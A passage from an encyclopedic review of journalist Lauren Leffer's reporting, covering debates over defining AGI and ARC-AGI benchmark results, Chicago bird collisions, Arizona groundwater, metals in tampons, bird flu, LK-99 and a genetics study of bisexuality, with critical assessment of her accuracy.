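| The "coffee test", often attributed to Steve Wozniak of Apple | Enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee |
| OpenAI's charter | Work autonomously and outperform humans at most economically valuable work |
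| Google DeepMind researchers, in 2023 | Reach one of five levels, from "emerging" to "superhuman", across a wide range of nonphysical tasks |

A system can meet one of these standards and fail others. The DeepMind researchers already classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" because it was at least as good as an unskilled person at many mental tasks. But it could not make coffee and did not outperform people at most paid work. The researchers' scheme did not specify which tasks to test, or how many a system must master to count as general. Meredith Ringel Morris, its lead author, told Leffer that choosing the tasks was still "an active area of research".

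Other sources rejected the idea itself. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, but that flexibility makes them poor long-term planners. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin objected that researchers had used the term in a way that dismissed work on narrower problems, such as games, that later helped the whole field.

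Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute described how, when robots kept struggling with physical objects, common definitions of general intelligence dropped physical work and came to mean what a person could do at a computer. Her account suggests that developers have dropped requirements machines could not meet, which complicates the familiar complaint that critics keep moving the goalposts. The public can also stop being impressed by the requirements machines do meet. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a later Scientific American piece by another writer, notes that GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test in 2025 barely made the news.

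In 2024, Leffer wanted a clearer definition. Without one, she wrote, it would be hard to discuss AGI, test for it or manage it. By the time of Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* the following March, she was questioning whether the concept was worth the trouble. The summary on her Science News author page calls the question "increasingly moot", which may be an editor's phrase, but the article supports it. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told her that it did not matter whether models were generally intelligent. Leffer concluded in her own voice that tying AI's impact to AGI "ignores all the trees for the forest", since AI was already changing drug research and schoolwork. (The article also dates the term to the mid-20th century, probably by confusion with "artificial intelligence", a name that researchers debated at a 1956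 workshop.)

Much of the article explains why tests do not settle the matter. Its main example is ARC-AGI, which François Chollet released in 2019. A model sees a few examples of coloured squares on a grid and has to work out the pattern. OpenAI's o3 did far better than earlier models, but José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València suspected that the test might mostly measure image recognition, because older language models could solve similar puzzles described in text. Chollet put o3's cost at about $30 a task in an efficient mode and $3,000 in a less efficient one. Leffer had reported figures of $17 and more than $1,000 two months earlier, apparently also from Chollet, and did not explain the difference.

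The doubts about o3 were reasonable. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that it scored only 3% on a harder version of the test. But newer models have since done much better. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on that version in November 2026, according to ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

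Leffer had also objected that researchers mostly gave models separate problems with known answers, whereas people often have to work out what the problem is. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, addresses part of this objection by putting models in unfamiliar games without instructions. The leading models scored under 1% at first. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

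David Rein of the AI evaluation group METR had told Leffer that benchmark results are weak evidence of how models perform in the real world. That objection applies even to a perfect score on a set of games, and someone deciding whether to use a model can reasonably ignore the argument about AGI. Lawmakers may not be able to ignore it. Mitchell and Pei Wang of Temple University told Leffer in 2024 that some official policies refer to AGI, so its definition could affect which systems those policies cover and who is responsible for what the systems do.

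## Reporting on wildlife, climate and health

Judging by their headlines, nearly half of Leffer's items for Scientific American are about subjects other than AI. None of the twenty stories on her Inverse page is about AI, and nearly half concern melting ice or a warming climate. She has also written for Hakai Magazine. Most of her stories for Audubon, the magazine of the bird conservation group the National Audubon Society, are about birds.

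### Birds and buildings

On the morning of October 5, 2023, staff of Chicago's Field Museum collected 964 dead birds and about 80 stunned ones around McCormick Place, a convention center on Lake Michigan. Audubon published Leffer's story, *More Than 1,000 Birds Collided With a Single Chicago Building in One Night*, the next day. Dave Willard, who had picked up birds there for about 40 years, told her the previous worst count was around 200. Another Field Museum scientist, Douglas Stotz, said the building normally kills 1,000 to 2,000 birds a year, according to Michigan Public's *Nearly 1,000 migrating birds died after crashing into Chicago building* (2023).

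Benjamin Van Doren, a migration researcher at the University of Illinois, attributed the high number of deaths to the weather. A storm before dawn forced the birds to fly low and try to land all at once, among bright lights that disorient them. He told Leffer that waves of migration that large are common. Even more birds passed over the following night, about 10 million over Cook County alone, yet Willard found only about 60 victims the next morning.

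The comparison between the two nights is good evidence that the number of birds was not the main cause. But it can't separate the effect of the weather from that of the lights, because Leffer did not report whether the convention center was still lit on the second night. She cited a 2021 study that found halving the number of lit windows could cut bird deaths at the building by 60%. A 60% cut would have left about 390 dead birds on October 5, still nearly twice the old record.

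Leffer pointed out that Illinois already had a law on bird-safe buildings, but it covered only new and renovated state-owned buildings. She also wrote that Audubon's own programs on lighting and building design were "making a big difference for birds", but gave no supporting figures.

Some of the early numbers were incomplete. Leffer reported that volunteers elsewhere in the city had found about 450 dead birds and 300 injured ones, but that their director was too busy with calls to confirm the count. All About Birds' *A Single Night of Bird Collisions in Chicago* later reported that more than 2,000 birds were collected from the city's sidewalks that morning. It also said the convention center was lit because workers were taking down one event and setting up another.

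Three months earlier, Leffer's Audubon article *Apparently Magpies and Crows Are Using "Anti-Bird Spikes" to Make Their Nests* had covered a Dutch study of three magpie nests and one crow nest built partly from the metal spikes that people fix to ledges to keep pigeons off. The researchers also found a record of another such crow nest from 2009. One magpie nest contained about 1,500 visible spikes. The spikes in two of the nests still had glue on them, which suggests that the birds had torn them off buildings, although nobody had seen a magpie or crow do so.

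The crows had woven the spikes into the base of the nest with the points facing inward, apparently just to make it solid. Magpies build a dome over their nests, often with thorny branches, and Auke-Florian Hiemstra, who led the study, thought they were using the spikes to keep other birds out. Leffer treated this as a possibility. The birds might have lacked thorny plants, and testing whether spikes protect a nest better would mean comparing the breeding success of many pairs. She had faced a similar difficulty in her bat paper, in showing what an observed behaviour is for, so her biology training may have helped here. She did not comment on the journal, which belongs to the Rotterdam museum whose director co-wrote the study.

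### Arizona's groundwater

Audubon's May 2025 article *Will Arizona Save Its Groundwater Before It's Gone for Good?* begins with Ed Curry, who has farmed chile peppers in southeastern Arizona for 54 years. After large out-of-state farms and dairies started operating nearby, Curry noticed water levels falling even in wells he was not using. Wells in the same basin draw on the same water, so a farmer who pumps less mostly leaves more for the neighbours. In 2023, Curry spent $600,000 on deeper wells.

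Arizona has regulated groundwater since 1980, but the law focused on cities and left groundwater in about 80% of the state unregulated. In nearly all rural areas, landowners could pump as much as they liked without measuring it. The Willcox basin, which supplies Curry's farm, was losing about 54,000 Olympic swimming pools of water a year, or roughly 135 million cubic metres.

In 2025, the state declared the basin an "active management area". Large users now have to report how much they pump, nobody may drill large new wells or irrigate additional farmland, and the state sets goals for reducing use. Leffer noted that the rules have drawbacks for farmers, because they limit trade in water rights and their formulas are tougher on people who have already cut back. Allowances based on past use would have that second effect, because a farmer who had wasted water would start with a larger share.

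Democrats and Republicans had both introduced bills to limit pumping across the state. Leffer wrote that either would slow the decline in rural areas and give residents more flexibility than the existing law. She did not say how the bills differed. That omission matters because earlier bills had failed and the parties would have to compromise to pass one.

She describes the effects on wildlife in more detail. West of the Willcox basin, groundwater feeds the San Pedro River. If the water table drops more than 6.5 feet below the surface, cottonwood and willow roots can no longer reach it reliably. The trees die, invasive shrubs such as salt cedar replace them, and birds such as the yellow warbler lose nesting sites and insects. Some of the damage is permanent, because drained soil can collapse and then hold less water.

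Leffer quoted nobody from the large farms and dairies or anyone who opposed regulation. Her magazine's publisher was also a party to the dispute. Haley Paul, the Audubon policy director she quoted, had urged a state committee to support stronger groundwater rules in testimony that Audubon published (Paul, 2021). The story identifies Paul's job, so readers could take this into account. The decline in groundwater is well supported. Phoenix New Times reported on a study that found Arizona was using up groundwater faster than most states in the Colorado River basin.

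### Health risks

In mid-2024, researchers reported finding metals in tampons, and Leffer covered the study for Inverse in *Lead, Arsenic, and Other Toxic Metals are Lurking in Commonly Purchased Tampons*. The researchers tested 30 tampons from 14 brands for 16 metals and metalloids (elements such as arsenic that share some properties of metals). They found 12 of the 16 in every sample, and arsenic and selenium in more than 95%. Several of these elements, including iron and zinc, are nutrients, but lead has no known safe level.

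Leffer reported how often the metals were found but not in what amounts. The average lead concentration was 120 billionths of a gram per gram of material, according to Boston University's *Toxins in Tampons* (2025). A tampon weighs two or three grams, so a typical one would contain about 0.3 micrograms of lead. The researchers measured the concentration by dissolving pieces of tampon in acid, according to NIEHS, the US government's environmental health institute. Acid releases metal that might never leave the tampon during use, so the measurement gives the most a user could absorb, not the likely dose.

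Leffer wrote that the study had not tested whether metals leach out, whether the body absorbs them or whether they do any harm. She quoted the researchers, who said they could not "speculate on potential harm". She herself called the "mere presence" of toxic metals worrying, and explained that the vaginal lining absorbs substances easily and that they then bypass the liver. Easy absorption is a good reason to do the further tests the researchers wanted, but it is not evidence of harm.

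Leffer reported that organic tampons generally contained more arsenic, possibly because cotton absorbs it from the soil. She left out that non-organic tampons contained more lead and that no type was consistently lower in most metals, according to Boston University. This is a more practical problem, because readers could easily conclude that non-organic tampons were the safer choice.

All the quotations in the story come from the study, a press statement and a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comment to CBS News. An outside doctor's view might have helped. In TIME's *Do You Really Need to Ditch Your Tampons Over Safety Concerns?*, Lee (2024) reported that doctors saw no need to panic. Kelly, in *Are Tampons Safe To Use?*, reports that the American College of Medical Toxicology has since said there is no evidence that tampons cause metal poisoning. This is only modest reassurance because,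 according to the health site GoodRx, no research has tested whether the metals reach the bloodstream. The FDA has started to study the question.

Leffer quoted six public health experts in *Can we prevent a bird flu pandemic in humans?*, a June 2024 article for Popular Science. By then, the H5N1 virus had spread to 90 dairy farms in 12 states and infected three dairy workers, all mildly. About half of the people with earlier confirmed infections had died, but Nahid Bhadelia of Boston University thought this greatly overstated the danger, because doctors tend to record only the worst cases when a virus first appears.

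Bhadelia also said Michigan had found the most cases because it tested the most, not because it had more virus. Leffer had dealt with the same problem of uneven observation in her bat study.

Her sources all wanted more testing, and she explained why farms resisted it. Owners feared losing their milk income, and many workers were undocumented and feared deportation. The government had begun to compensate owners, and the epidemiologist Celine Gounder wanted similar protection for workers who came forward, possibly including legal status.

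The story's warning about raw milk contains a misleading figure. Leffer wrote that at least one in five milk samples contained the virus, and that anyone drinking raw milk was "opting to potentially trigger a public health crisis". The figure appears to come from FDA tests of pasteurized retail milk, which found fragments of the virus's genetic material but no live virus. The advice to avoid raw milk was still sound, since cats had died after drinking milk from infected cows.

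### Disputed science

In July 2023, South Korean researchers posted two papers claiming that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. A superconductor carries electricity without loss, but the known ones work only when very cold or under great pressure. The evidence included unusually low electrical resistance and a sample that partly floated above a magnet, according to Monash Lens' *Hopes fade for ‘room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99, but quantum zero-resistance research continues*.

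By the time Leffer wrote *The Superconductor Sensation Has Fizzled, and That’s Fine* for Scientific American in mid-August, other laboratories had checked the claims. She called them "all but debunked" and reported that ferromagnetism, the kind of magnetism found in iron, could explain the floating. She did not explain the low resistance, which TechSpot reported that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had traced to copper sulfide, an impurity. The resistance dropped sharply at about 112°C in samples with a lot of copper sulfide, close to what the Korean team had seen, but rose gradually as the material cooled in samples with little.

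Leffer spent most of her story on whether LK-99 would have done much for the climate even if the claims had been true. It would also have had to carry high currents, bend into wire and be cheap to make. Nadya Mason, a physicist at the University of Illinois, said modern power grids lose only about 5% of their energy as heat, too little for a better wire to solve climate change. Pablo Duenas Martinez of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said energy researchers were more concerned with batteries, and that upgrading old power lines would already reduce losses.

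Mason's argument is right, but 5% is still a lot of electricity. In the United States, that is roughly 200 terawatt-hours a year, more than de Vries's estimate for new AI servers worldwide. Scientific American called that estimate "shocking" in a headline two months later. Leffer acknowledged that a practical room-temperature superconductor would be an "enormous boon". She concluded that the excitement showed people's "propensity for wishful thinking" and added, without attribution, that leaving fossil fuels behind would mean rethinking "economic myths of infinite growth".

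Scientific American's *Is Bisexuality Genetic?*, from early 2024, covered a dispute over how to interpret a genetic study. Jianzhi Zhang of the University of Michigan and a coauthor used data on about 450,000 people from UK Biobank, a British health database. They ran a genome-wide association study, which looks for gene variants that are more common in people with a particular trait. They proposed an evolutionary explanation for bisexual behaviour in men that depends on several links.

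| Link in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Some gene variants are more common in men who report sex with both men and women | DNA and survey answers |
| The same variants are associated with risk-taking | One survey question: "Would you describe yourself as someone who takes risks?" |
| Among men who report sex only with women, the variants are associated with having more partners | DNA and survey answers |
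| Men with more partners had more children, so the variants persisted | A correlation the paper describes in premodern societies |

Robbee Wedow of Purdue University, who coauthored a large 2019 study of same-sex behaviour, told Leffer that the correlations were technically correct but the results were "overhyped". Agustín Fuentes, an anthropologist at Princeton University, said that such studies reveal nothing about cause and effect. The survey answers are also doubtful, because participants were 40 to 69 years old when they joined and sex between men was a crime in Scotland and Northern Ireland until the early 1980s, so some may have hidden their histories. Zhang replied that the paper reported only a genetic overlap between risk-taking and bisexual behaviour, not that either causes the other.

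Leffer's best evidence that society matters came from the 2019 study. People born in 1970 reported about three times as much same-sex behaviour as people born in 1940, and genes do not change that quickly. She was less careful with heritability, writing that genes contribute to between 8 and 25 percent "of sexual orientation". The estimate is the share of variation in same-sex behaviour across a population that is associated with genetic differences, and it can't be used to divide one person's orientation into genetic and social parts.

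In the article, Leffer left most of the criticism to her sources. She was more direct in Leffer and Bose's *What Do You Mean, Bisexual People Are ‘Risk-Taking’?*, a podcast on the same study, where she spoke of "evolutionary hunches extrapolated a bit too far" and criticized other outlets' "overly simplistic headlines". When her cohost suggested that questions about sex might have influenced how men answered the question about risk, Leffer said this was possible but would need much more research. The podcast quoted Zhang's main finding but left out his reply to the critics.
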